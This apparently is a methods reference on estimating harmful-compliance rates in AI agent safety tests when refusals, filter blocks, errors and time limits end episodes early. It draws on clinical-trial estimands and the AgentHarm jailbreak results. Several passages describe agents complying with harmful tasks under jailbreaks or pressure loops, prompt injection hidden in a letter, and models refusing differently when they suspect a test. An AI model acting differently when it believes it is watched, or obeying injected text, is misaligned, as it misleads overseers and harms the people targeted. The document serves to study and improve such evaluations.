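# Measuring harmful compliance in AI agents when refusals, errors and halts end the test early

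## How can a test end before the agent makes the choice being measured?

Safety tests of AI agents estimate how often an agent does something harmful when a user asks for it, an attacker tricks the agent into it, or the situation pushes the agent toward it. Evaluators run the test many times and count the harmful runs, but many runs stop before the agent can choose whether to take the harmful action. The model declines at the first message, a filter blocks the run, the test software crashes, or the run hits its time limit. The evaluator then has to decide how to count these runs without seeing what the agent would have done.

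An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work toward a goal. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, makes one decision after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the task. A run can end on any pass through the loop.

An episode is one run of an agent on one test task, from the first prompt to the end. The choice point is the moment in an episode when the agent can take or decline the harmful action being studied.

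To test whether an agent will send a fraudulent email, an evaluator might build a mock office with a mailbox, an address book and a tool that sends messages, with no link to the outside world. The prompt tells the agent to write to a customer, posing as the customer's bank, and ask for a password. The agent looks up the customer, opens an old letter from the bank to copy its tone, and writes a draft. The choice point comes when the agent has a finished draft and a working send tool. If the agent calls the tool, the evaluator scores the episode as harmful. If it deletes the draft or tells the user that it won't send it, the episode is harmless but still counts as a reached episode, meaning one in which the agent got as far as the choice.

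The evaluator decides where the choice point sits. If an agent answers the first prompt with "I can't help with that", it has made a good choice if the choice point is that prompt, but it has ended the episode before the choice if the choice point is at the send tool. Either placement is defensible, but the evaluator has to set it before looking at the results.

### Four kinds of early stop

An early stop occurs when an episode ends before the choice point. In a model refusal, the model declines, in words or by not acting. In a provider block, a filter that the provider runs outside the model stops the request or the answer. In an error, the software or the connection fails. In a halt, the evaluator or a limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cuts the episode off.

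Model refusals are the hardest to find afterwards because they are ordinary text. When an agent scored lower than expected on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, Dubois and colleagues read some of the low-scoring logs and found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped making progress halfway. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed others. Models phrase refusals in many ways, so a person or another model has to read the logs.

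A provider block leaves a clearer record, but it may not appear as an error. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, a filter that intervenes while the model is writing ends the answer with the stop reason "refusal", and a further field can name the policy area, such as cyber. The response still arrives with code 200, which means success on the web, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss the block. A request that fails the input checks does return an error, code 400. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes the same "refusal" value as Claude having refused to respond, so an evaluator who relies on that description will record provider blocks as model refusals.

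In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation software, the severity of an error determines which results are saved. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that a bug or an unreliable connection produces a log with the status "error" that keeps every episode completed before the failure. If the whole process ends abruptly, for example in a power cut, the status stays at "started", and the log lacks the episodes still running and any finished ones that the software had not yet written to disk. By default, Inspect does not treat a content-filter stop as an error. The episode continues, and the scorer grades whatever the agent produced. UK AISI's *Eval Logs* describes an option to record each of these stops in the log as a warning.

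Halts are usually the easiest to identify. For instance, Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "max_tokens" when an answer reaches its token limit.

An evaluator who checks only the mailbox at the end misses all of this detail, because no email went out in any of the four cases. The same was true when an agent reached the choice, noticed that nobody had authorised it to write in a bank's name, and paused to ask. A benchmark that scores only the finished task gives that pause the same score as a silent failure.

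### Where the stops come from

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much the source of a stop can vary. Both use tasks from biology, which providers filter heavily.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each, with the same system prompt. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set keeps the task the same but changes the target, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin. The rate of strict refusals, which include flat refusals and deflections, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The prompts are single questions, not agent episodes, but an agent that refuses its opening prompt ends the episode before it reaches the choice being measured. One model might therefore reach that choice almost every time, while another rarely does on the same tasks.

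Part of that spread comes from differences between providers. After adjusting for task type and risk level, the odds of refusal for the four Anthropic models were about 21 times those for the rest, with a wide interval of 5.7 to 77.6 after allowing for the small number of models. Of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals, 2,218 were labeled "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the access path, which includes filters and everything else between the customer and the model's answer, rather than of the trained model alone. That interpretation is plausible, but this evidence is indirect because the main benchmark did not identify whether each refusal came from a filter or the model. A side test of 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse provides better support, since every Anthropic refusal in it was returned as content filtering. The provider effect does not explain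 the top of the range, because Kimi K2.6 is not an Anthropic model.

The spread has persisted in later additions. The live *RefusalBench* table, kept by Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark, puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 83% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 7%, though the panel of judges has partly changed.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, separated provider blocks from refusals by the model itself in tests of agents. They ran 16 pairings of model and agent software three times each on 107 tasks, of which 61 were routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 concealed a hazard. A program first sorted each run into provider block, software error or genuine attempt, using the marks that each provider's filter leaves (xAI's returns "Content violates usage guidelines"). When the agent's job was to do the task, a judge model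 then read the full record for refusals by the model itself. Of 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a scored verdict, and the other 509, about one in ten, produced nothing usable.

According to LatchBio's summary of its study *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, most refusals came from the provider's filter when the agent only had to judge whether a task should be accepted or refused. Under this framing, in one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 20%, for a total of 60%. When GPT-5.5 was asked to carry out the routine tasks directly, the filter again stopped 40%, but the model declined only 4%. Only the model's rate changed with the framing, which fits the view of Wintermute and colleagues that the filters respond to surface wording.

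One kind of stop can also hide another, because the model has no chance to refuse a task that a filter has already stopped. In the same figures, the model refused 20% of all tasks, which is one in three of the 60% that got past the filter. It is unknown how the model would have responded to the 40% that the filter stopped.

### Outcomes nobody recorded and outcomes that never existed

Medical statisticians met a similar problem in trials where some patients die before a doctor can measure an outcome such as quality of life. Deng, Chang and Zhou (2021), in *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding*, distinguish this problem, called truncation by death, from ordinary missing data such as censoring, where the outcome exists but nobody recorded it. After truncation by death, the outcome is undefined because a dead patient has no quality of life to measure.

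An agent test can lose the record of a choice the agent made, or end before the agent makes that choice. Suppose the agent sends the fraudulent email and the machine loses power before the log is saved to disk. The harmful act happened, and the evaluator may be able to recover the record, because Inspect keeps a separate store of unsaved results for three days after a crash. If the model instead refuses at the first prompt, it never drafts the email or decides whether to send it, so there is no decision to recover.

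An evaluator can still ask what the agent would have done had the episode continued, but must specify how that hypothetical episode differs from the real one. For an error, it is simply the same episode without the bug. For a provider block, it is an episode with the filter off, which may be of no interest if the filter is always on in real use. A model refusal is harder, because an agent that did not refuse would in some sense be a different agent, and it isn't clear that its behaviour would be evidence about the one under test.

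Once the evaluator has specified how the test would have continued to the choice, the standard categories of missing data apply. They are based on what the chance of a missing outcome depends on.

- **Missing completely at random** means that the chance is unrelated to anything about the episode. A power cut in the server room is the textbook case. Weidener and colleagues lost six of 13,395 trials to timeouts and judged the loss non-systematic, which is close to this. (All six fell on just two of the 141 prompts, which looks a little bunched, but six trials can hardly move a rate.)
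- **Missing at random**, a confusing name, means that the chance depends only on things the evaluator has recorded. Say a bug crashes the email tool whenever the draft has an attachment, and the log shows which drafts had one. Among drafts with attachments, the crash has nothing to do with whether the agent would have pressed send.
- **Missing not at random** means that the chance depends on the missing outcome itself, even after allowing for everything recorded. A filter that reads the answer as the model writes it will tend to stop the episodes in which the model has begun to write a convincing fraud. Those are the episodes most likely to have ended in harm.

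Refusals depend on some recorded variables, especially the task. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused on every attempt at a task that involved disguising DNA sequences from the screening that DNA suppliers use. On a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 refused, and it did so rarely. If refusals depended only on the task, comparing episodes within each task would correct for the missing outcomes. But this cannot be checked from the logs, because the check requires those same outcomes.

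### A running example

Suppose an evaluator runs the email test 100 times, with these results:

| How the episode ended | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Model refusal | 50 |
| Provider block | 10 |
| Error | 10 |
| Reached the choice, no email sent | 18 |
| Reached the choice, fraudulent email sent | 12 |

Harm can be reported as either of two rates. Harm per attempt divides the harmful episodes by all episodes started, which gives 12 out of 100, or 12%. Harm given a choice divides them by the episodes in which the agent reached the choice, which gives 12 out of 30, or 40%. Both calculations are correct, and which one to report depends on the question. Neither rate shows what would have happened in the other 70 episodes, where a wide range of outcomes is possible. The rest of the reference explains the gap between 12% and 40%.

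Neither rate measures manipulability, which is how much an attack or other pressure raises the chance of the harmful choice compared with the same task without it. If an agent makes the harmful choice 40% of the time under attack and 38% of the time without one, the attack has added only two percentage points, and most of the harmful choices have some other cause. If the second figure is 5%, the attack has added 35 points. The 100 episodes above come from a single condition, so they cannot be used to calculate manipulability. A second set of episodes would supply the comparison, but some of those would also end in refusals, blocks and errors, probably in different numbers.

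## Which rate answers which question?

The email test gave two correct rates, 12% and 40%. To choose between them, an evaluator has to start from the decision the rate will inform. That decision determines the target quantity (the "estimand" in statistics), which is the exact rate or difference the evaluation is meant to estimate.

### Four target quantities

Two symbols help keep the targets apart. R is 1 if an episode reaches the choice point and 0 if it stops early. H is 1 if the agent takes the harmful action and 0 if it doesn't.

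Harm per attempt is Pr(H = 1), the probability that an episode ends in harm when the system runs as it will in real use, with its refusals and filters in place. A company deciding whether to release the email agent needs this rate, and so does a regulator estimating how much fraud to expect. At a rate of 12%, about 1,200 of every 10,000 similar requests would lead to a fraudulent email.

Harm given a choice, Pr(H = 1 | R = 1), is the share of episodes with harm among those that reached the choice. A developer would use it to learn how the model behaves once it has a finished draft and a working send tool. Multiplying it by the share of episodes that reach the choice gives the rate of harm across all episodes: Pr(H = 1) = Pr(R = 1) × Pr(H = 1 | R = 1), or 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. A security team that expects attackers to get past the refusals may also want harm given a choice, but the 40% comes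 only from episodes that the model and the filter let through, and it might not hold for the rest.

Some decisions are about a system that differs from the tested one in a single part. Before a provider gives vetted customers access without the filter, it needs to know Pr(H(no filter) = 1), where H(no filter) is the result an episode would have had with the filter off and everything else unchanged. A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know the same rate, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the provider's filter. In the email test, ignoring errors, the number of harmful episodes without the filter would be the 12 that ended in harm plus however many of the 10 blocked ones would have done so.

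The last target concerns an attack, such as an instruction that someone has hidden in the bank's old letter. A team choosing between two defences needs to know whether the attack changes what the agent does at the send tool, or only gets more episodes to that point. It therefore compares harm with and without the attack in the always-reaching group, the cases that would reach the choice either way:

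Pr(H(attack) = 1 | R(attack) = R(no attack) = 1) − Pr(H(no attack) = 1 | R(attack) = R(no attack) = 1)

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, split the error of any analysis into two parts, which here are reporting the wrong rate and estimating the right one badly. An evaluator who needs harm per attempt but reports 40% is off by 28 percentage points. That whole error is a difference in target, so running more episodes will not shrink it. Another evaluator wants the rate without the filter, drops the 10 blocked episodes and reports 12 out of 90, or 13.3%. If 8 of the 10 would have ended in harm, the right answer is 20%. The 6.7-point gap is bias, because the evaluator chose the right rate but made a wrong assumption about the blocked episodes.

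### Is a refusal an outcome or a missing value?

The case for counting a refusal as "no harm" is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a fraudster who gets a refusal has no email to send. Leaving refusals out can also make a cautious model look reckless. If a model refuses 99 requests out of 100 and sends the email once, its harmful compliance rate without the refusals is 100%.

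An evaluator who wants to know what the agent does at the send tool has reason to treat refusals as missing, because a refusal at the first prompt doesn't show what the agent would have done there. Suppose agent A refuses 90 requests out of 100 and sends the email in 9 of the other 10, while agent B never refuses and sends it in 9 of 100. Both have a harm per attempt of 9%. But if somebody finds a wording that gets past A's refusals, A could be far more dangerous than B.

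The same problem arises in economics. *A matching framework for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) gives the example of estimating a training programme's effect on salaries when some trainees stay unemployed. Setting the missing salaries to zero gives a well-defined effect, but it mixes the programme's effect on finding work with its effect on pay. Counting refusals as "no harm" in an agent test similarly mixes how often the model refuses with how it acts when it doesn't. If a developer makes the model refuse more often, harm per attempt falls, even if the model behaves the same way when it reaches the send tool.

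"Missing" is shorthand. If an episode ends before the agent makes a choice, there is no choice to record, just as a patient who has died has no later outcome to measure (truncation by death). The missing value belongs to a different episode, which the evaluator has to specify.

So neither side is right for every target. A refusal is an outcome when the target describes a system that includes the refusal, and a missing value when the target concerns the choice that the refusal prevented. The table applies this distinction to each kind of early stop. "Outcome" means that the episode counts as "no harm" because of the stop, and "missing" means that the stop leaves the episode without a value. The rows for errors and halts apply when the cause exists only in the test, such as a bug in the mock mailbox or a time limit that the evaluator set.

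| Early stop | Harm per attempt, as deployed | Harm given a choice | Harm with the filter removed | Attack's effect in the always-reaching group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | outcome | missing | outcome | missing |
| Provider block | outcome | missing | missing | missing |
| Error | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Halt | missing | missing | missing | missing |

If the deployed agent runs under the same time limit as the test, a halt counts as an outcome in the columns for harm per attempt and harm with the filter removed.

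The evaluator leaves the blanks empty when measuring harm given a choice or the attack's effect, because both concern only cases that reach the choice. The other two targets cover every attempt, so the evaluator has to fill the blanks with estimates. This affects even the 12% rate, which counts the 10 errors as harmless. Some of those attempts might have ended in harm without the bug, so 12% is the lowest rate for the deployed system that fits the results.

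### How clinical trials handle interrupted patients

Drug regulators settled on a common vocabulary for this in 2019, when the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared rules for drug trials, adopted guideline E9(R1), *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*. The guideline uses the term "intercurrent event" for anything after the start of treatment that changes the meaning of a measurement or prevents it from existing, such as a switch to another drug, or death. If a cancer patient switches drugs, the trial's designers have to specify, as part of the trial's question, how to treat the switch. The guideline separates such events from missing data, which arise, for example, when the trial ends before a patient's disease has run its course. The statistician then has to handle the missing data, but the trial's question stays the same.

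Model refusals and provider blocks correspond to intercurrent events if they also happen in real use. Errors and halts that happen only because of the test correspond to missing data. ICH also asks trial staff to plan how to record why data are missing, since a patient listed as "loss to follow-up" may have quit a drug that didn't work. Similarly, when an agent log lists a provider block as a generic error, readers can't tell why the run ended.

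The guideline lists five strategies for intercurrent events, and an evaluator can use different ones for different events in the same test. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* illustrates three of them with a pain trial in which some patients take extra painkillers against the rules. The analyst can use these patients' pain scores as they stand, set the later scores to missing, or assign a worst value, and each choice answers a different question.

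The *treatment policy* strategy uses the scores as they stand. In an agent test, the episode continues after a refusal and whatever happens next is scored. If the agent declines, the user insists and the agent then sends the email, the episode counts as harmful. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a set-up where agents can comply after refusing. The software kept some agents in an automatic loop that they could not leave without attempting the task, and some of them began to comply. If the refusal ends the episode, there are no later scores to use, just as there are none after a death.

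A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. Counting a refusal as "no harm" is a composite strategy, and it gives the rate of harm per attempt. Clinical trials usually give the event a bad value, so a patient who stops treatment because of side effects counts as a failure. But when a safety test counts an early stop as "no harm", it gives the event the best possible value. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can mislead in a covid-19 study. Patients who die may spend fewer days on a ventilator, so death looks like a good result unless the researchers score it as a bad one. Similarly, an agent that always breaks down would look safe because it sends no fraudulent emails.

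Under a *hypothetical* strategy, the evaluator asks what would have happened without the event. This is the target with the filter removed, and it is only as clear as the description of how the event is removed. Kahan and colleagues point out that patients who stop an asthma drug because of mild headaches might have continued with a painkiller, on a lower dose, or despite the headaches, with possibly different results. "If the model had not refused" is just as vague. The evaluator could reword the prompt, retrain the model until it stops refusing, or write the first words of a compliant answer for it, and the three resulting rates might differ.

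The *while on treatment* strategy uses only what happened before the event. An evaluator could score the harmful steps the agent completed before it stopped, such as looking up the victim's address. But episodes stop at different times, so an attack that provokes earlier refusals leaves less time for harmful steps and can appear to reduce harm for that reason alone. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) raises the same objection for trials that measure patients repeatedly, where it becomes hard to say which outcome the estimated effect refers to.

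A *principal stratum* strategy restricts the question to patients who would, or would not, have the event under the treatments being compared. The always-reaching group is one such stratum. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a trial of two ways to give fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Doctors cancelled some operations after the patients had joined the trial, and fluids given during surgery can't help a patient who doesn't have surgery, so the researchers asked about patients who would have surgery whichever arm they were in.

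The strategies also differ in the assumptions they need. According to Kahan and colleagues, a randomised trial with complete records can estimate the treatment policy, composite and while-on-treatment targets with few assumptions, while the hypothetical and principal stratum targets need assumptions that the trial's own data cannot test. That is a good reason to report harm per attempt even when it isn't the most interesting rate, but it doesn't justify presenting that rate as the answer to a different question. ICH wants researchers to define the target before they design the trial, which also stops them from picking whichever rate looks better afterwards.

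*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents. It defines three causal effects of intervening at random points while an agent works, each measured on the result at the end of the run, such as task success or a safety violation. Task success suits this well because a run that stops early has failed. But if a harmful choice never came up, the evaluator still has to decide what value to enter for it.

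### The same block, coded in opposite ways

Published benchmarks differ on that decision. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) sent 480 prompts to each of five AI systems to see how much dangerous biomedical detail the answers would contain. The prompts disguise 24 harmful aims, for example as a dissertation chapter or as work on a historical archive. A program graded each answer from level 0 (refusal) to level 3 (a complete procedure). The main measure is the share of answers at level 2 (relevant quantities, materials or some of the steps) or above.

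Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol produced provider blocks, on 93 of the 480 prompts. Zhu and colleagues put these at level 0, because the person asking gets no answer, and then repeated the calculation without them:

| GPT-5.6-Sol answers at | All 480 prompts, blocks at level 0 | The 387 prompts without a block |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or above | 26.5% | 32.8% |
| Level 2 or above | 21.5% | 26.6% |
| Level 3 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

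Each prompt is a single question, so the answer is the choice point. A refusal by the model counts as a harmless choice, and a block is the only early stop in the table. The left column gives harm per attempt, and the right column gives harm given a choice. Zhu and colleagues describe the second calculation as a sensitivity check, but in trial terminology a sensitivity analysis has to keep the same target, and this one changes it. The two columns can therefore differ without either being doubtful. The right column would match the rate without the filter only if the 93 blocked prompts would have drawn detailed answers as often as the others did.

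*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can recognise offensive jokes, uses the opposite label. Models had to label jokes, memes and short videos as harmful or safe. When a provider returned a blocked or empty answer, the researchers entered "harmful" so that no model could improve its score by skipping difficult items. Here "harmful" describes the joke, not the model's behaviour. Both benchmarks give the system credit for caution, one by assuming that it disclosed nothing and the other by assuming that it flagged the joke. But anyone who pools their results by label will count the same event as harmful in one benchmark and safe in the other.

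In *Harm or Humor*, the choice hardly mattered. Blocked or empty answers made up at most 0.5% of the items for any model and type of material, and Sharshar and colleagues conclude that they did not materially affect the results. They also say that the coding of these answers contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's low scores, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. Gemini 3 Pro was 5.1 points less accurate on English memes than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had 18 blocked or empty answers across all memes, and even if all 18 were on harmless English memes, they would lower its accuracy on English memes by about half a point.

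The way an evaluator codes blocked items can change a rate over all items by at most the share that were blocked. If that share is 0.5%, the choice makes little difference. In *BioDisclose*, 19.4% of GPT-5.6-Sol's items were blocked. Coding all 93 as disclosures would be an odd choice, but it would raise the model's rate from 21.5% to 40.8%, making it look worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.7%) instead of better.

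### Refusals caused by suspicion of a test

So far, this report has counted a model's refusal as an outcome when measuring harm per attempt. That rule is harder to justify when the model refuses because it suspects it is being tested. The model does refuse, and no email goes out, but it might send the email for a real customer.

The trial literature has a condition that helps. Kahan and colleagues allow the treatment policy strategy to stand for routine practice only if the event would also occur in routine practice. For an agent, a refusal that would recur in deployment is an outcome. One that depends on the test is an outcome for the rate in the test and a missing value for the rate in deployment. Suppose 20 of the 50 refusals in the email test came from suspicion. If those 20 episodes would have reached the choice in real use and gone like the 30 that did reach it, they would have added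 8 fraudulent emails, and harm per attempt would be 20% instead of 12%. If the agent would have refused anyway, the rate stays at 12%. (Suspicion can also affect the reached episodes. Some of the 18 harmless choices might have been harmful without it, and an agent that thinks nothing is real might take more risks.)

Refusals and suspicion do go together. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, which they had picked because they drew the most suspicion. They then sorted the runs by what the model wrote in its reasoning:

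| What the model wrote about being tested | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 79.8% |

A blatantly harmful prompt may produce both suspicion and refusal, so the 45-point gap between the first and last rows doesn't show that suspicion causes refusals. Giving every prompt equal weight narrows the gap to about 35 points, which suggests that the mix of prompts explains some of it. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had contained none. The largest contrast they highlight was 21.9 points, between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. (They say in their discussion that sentences about the ability to refuse led to fewer refusals, although one passage in their results gives the opposite signs.) The contrast is causal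 evidence that the kind of suspicion matters, but it doesn't give the refusal rate in deployment, because both sentences state that the model is being tested.

A more direct approach is to remove the suspicion and run the test again. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the internal units of another open model, QwQ-32B, that were most distinctive when it wrote about being tested, and held 5,000 of them at their ordinary level. Written suspicion almost disappeared and refusals fell, but refusals also fell in runs where the model had voiced no suspicion. Written suspicion accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the same units' direct contribution to refusal. The intervention had weakened the model's tendency to refuse along with its suspicion, so the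 lower refusal rate can't stand in for the rate in deployment. The small share for written suspicion also doesn't establish that suspicion had little effect on refusals, because a measure of unspoken awareness fell too.

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is not a reliable check. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told models to cover up crimes and added a sentence asking whether this was a test or real use. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently answered that it was a test, and GPT 5.2 did so in 7 of 10 runs. The transcripts showed that the models took the added sentence itself as a clue, so their answers do not reveal what they had assumed in the original runs.

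An evaluator can at least report in how many refusals the model said it suspected a test, and show the deployment rate both with those refusals counted as "no harm" and with them treated as missing. This matters most when comparing models. In research-sabotage tasks, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If suspicion does lead to refusals, such a test will make the more suspicious model look safer than it would be in real use, where the ranking of the two models could reverse.

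## What goes wrong when refused episodes are dropped?

An evaluator who drops refused episodes measures roughly the rate of harm given a choice. That rate correctly describes the remaining episodes, but comparing it between two conditions, such as with and without an attack, can mislead because the attack also changes which episodes remain.

### How the rate can fall while harm rises

Harm per attempt is the product of two factors, the share of episodes that reach the choice and harm given a choice, and an attack can push them in opposite directions. Suppose the evaluator repeats the email test with an attack that removes all 50 refusals and leaves the 10 provider blocks and 10 errors as they were:

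| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes started | 100 | 100 |
| Reached the choice | 30 | 80 |
| Fraudulent email sent | 12 | 28 |
| Harm per attempt | 12% | 28% |
| Harm given a choice | 40% | 35% |

The attack more than doubles the number of fraudulent emails, yet harm given a choice falls by five points. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think the attack had made the agent slightly safer.

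The five-point drop comes from mixing two groups. Of the 80 attacked episodes that reach the choice, 30 would have reached it anyway (the always-reaching group) and 50 reach it only because of the attack. Suppose the agent sends the email in 15 of the 30 and in 13 of the 50. The harm rate in the always-reaching group has then risen from 40% to 50%, but the rate in the other group is 26%, which brings the average across all 80 down to 35%.

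The same split works for any numbers. Let s be the newcomers' share of the attacked episodes that reach the choice (here 50 of 80, or 0.625), and let N be the rate of harm among them. Let A(attack) and A(no attack) be the rates in the always-reaching group. The change in harm given a choice is then

[(1 − s) × A(attack) + s × N] − A(no attack) = [A(attack) − A(no attack)] + s × [N − A(attack)]

The first bracket on the right is the attack's effect in the always-reaching group, here +10 points. The rest is selection bias: 0.625 × (26 − 50), or −15 points. Running more episodes doesn't shrink it. It disappears only if the attack brings no new episodes to the choice, or if the newcomers end in harm as often as the others do under attack. (The formula assumes monotonicity, meaning that the attack never stops an episode that would otherwise have reached the choice. If it does stop some, they add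 a similar term.)

The evaluator can see the total of 28 emails in the log, but not the split. If the split were 5 and 23 instead of 15 and 13, every row of the table would be the same, but the attack's effect in the always-reaching group would be −23 points.

### Why the remaining episodes are not comparable

The newcomers usually differ from the others for a reason, which a small causal diagram makes visible. Each arrow means "affects":

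```
attack strength ---> reaches the choice <--- task severity
       |                                          |
       +------------> harmful choice <------------+
```

The evaluator decides which tasks get the attack, so attack strength and task severity are unrelated across all episodes. But both affect whether an episode reaches the choice. Severe tasks without an attack mostly end in a refusal, so an episode that reaches the choice without an attack probably had a mild task. Attack strength and severity are therefore correlated among the episodes that reach the choice. Statisticians call a shared effect, such as reaching the choice, a collider, and selecting on it makes its causes correlated.

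Suppose half the email tasks target an ordinary customer and half a frail pensioner. Without the attack, the 30 reached episodes might include 4 pensioners (13%), and with it the 80 might include 38 (48%). If the agent also hesitates more at the send tool when the victim is frail, harm given a choice will fall even if the attack doesn't affect the agent's decision at the send tool. Comparing pensioners only with pensioners would fix this example, but other features of a task can also affect both the refusal and the later choice, and the evaluator may not have recorded them.

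*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) describes the same problem in records of police stops. A civilian's race corresponds to the attack, being stopped corresponds to reaching the choice, and the outcome is whether police use force. Suppose officers stop white people only when they see a serious crime such as an assault, but stop everyone else whatever they are doing. The white people in the records will then be more dangerous on average, so officers will use force on a larger share of them. A researcher who has only those records could conclude that the officers are biased against white people when they are biased against everyone else.

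The error can be large. For New York City between 2003 and 2013, an analysis that ignores bias in stopping would attribute about 10,000 handcuffings of Black and Hispanic civilians to racial bias, while Knox and colleagues estimate about 56,000. Their estimate relies on an outside figure for how many stops were discriminatory, and a later *Corrigendum* deals with the values they used for it, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size. They also argue that adding control variables often can't remove the bias, because records don't capture factors such as an officer's suspicion. To learn what would happen if officers had to make the stop regardless, a researcher would have to assume that nothing unrecorded affects both the stop and the use of force, an assumption they consider untenable.

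A test log should list every episode started, unlike police records, which leave out the people whom officers saw and let go. An agent evaluator can therefore report harm per attempt alongside the conditional rate.

### Two test sets, two opposite movements

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) reports both kinds of rate for 15 models. The models are now out of date, but the tables show the problem clearly.

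The benchmark has 110 malicious base tasks in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. One asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. Each task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for 440 in total. Of these, 264 form a public test set and 132 a private one, and the rest are for tuning. The tools are harmless imitations. (For Google's Gemini models, the researchers left out about 16% of tasks because of a software error.)

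Most of the grading uses fixed checks, such as whether the email went to the forger's address. A run that passes some checks gets partial credit, and the harm score is the average over all tasks. Separately, a judge model, GPT-4o, reads the agent's messages and tags refusals. The non-refusal harm score is the average over the untagged runs. The harm score therefore corresponds roughly to harm per attempt and the non-refusal score to harm given a choice, although both average partial credit instead of counting harmful episodes.

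The researchers ran each model with the plain request and again with a jailbreak, a fixed set of rules placed before the request to discourage refusals. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the third row worked out from the refusal rates:

| | Public, no attack | Public, jailbreak | Private, no attack | Private, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 13.5% | 68.7% | 12.0% | 68.9% |
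| Refusals | 85.2% | 16.7% | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Tasks not refused | 39 of 264 | 220 of 264 | 35 of 132 | 112 of 132 |
| Non-refusal harm score | 91.0% | 81.9% | 37.4% | 80.7% |

The harm score rises about fivefold on both sets. The non-refusal score falls by 9 points on the public set and rises by 43 on the private one.

The fall on the public set could occur without any change in how the agent handles a given task. Without the jailbreak, the agent had refused at least 181 of the 220 tasks in the jailbreak column. If the original 39 tasks kept their average of 91%, the other 181 would need to average only about 80% to produce the 81.9%. That is close to the model's score of 82.0% on harmless versions of the same tasks. The most likely explanation is that the 39 tasks were unusually easy for the agent to finish, and the jailbreak added tasks of more typical difficulty.

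A change in the mix of attempted tasks does not explain the rise on the private set as easily. The 35 tasks that the agent attempted without the jailbreak earned credit equal to 13 complete tasks. If all 35 had stayed in the count with the same scores, the 77 newly attempted tasks would have needed to average slightly above 100%. Either the jailbreak raised the scores on tasks the agent already attempted, or it led the agent to refuse some of them. The first seems much more likely, because refusals fell from 97 to 20.

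Some of the low-scoring runs before the jailbreak may have been half-hearted attempts. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe GPT-4o making a first tool call and then writing a respectful message when the task asked for a derogatory one. Such a run can earn some credit without looking like a refusal. Other runs may have been refusals that the judge missed. If it missed 21, the 14 real attempts would have averaged about 94%, and the true refusal rate would have been 89%, both much closer to the public set. Claude 3 Opus shows a similar pattern, with fewer tagged refusals on the private set than on the public one (66.7% against 85.2%), a much lower non-refusal score (30.8% against 72.2%) and almost the same harm score. The tables don't show which explanation is right.

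The small number of tasks adds to the uncertainty. Each base task has four versions, so the 39 public tasks could come from as few as ten base tasks, and the 35 private ones from as few as nine. Either average could therefore depend on just a few requests.

Dropping runs tagged as refusals discards harm that the benchmark measured, because these runs can also earn credit. The agent may refuse only after several tool calls, when it has already passed some of the checks. On the private set without the jailbreak, runs tagged as refusals account for about a sixth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score. The share is much larger when the researchers force the model to call a tool. In that setting, Claude 3 Opus had a harm score of 29.5% on the public set with 84.5% of runs tagged as refusals, and those runs supplied more than half of the score.

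### What the non-refusal score is good for

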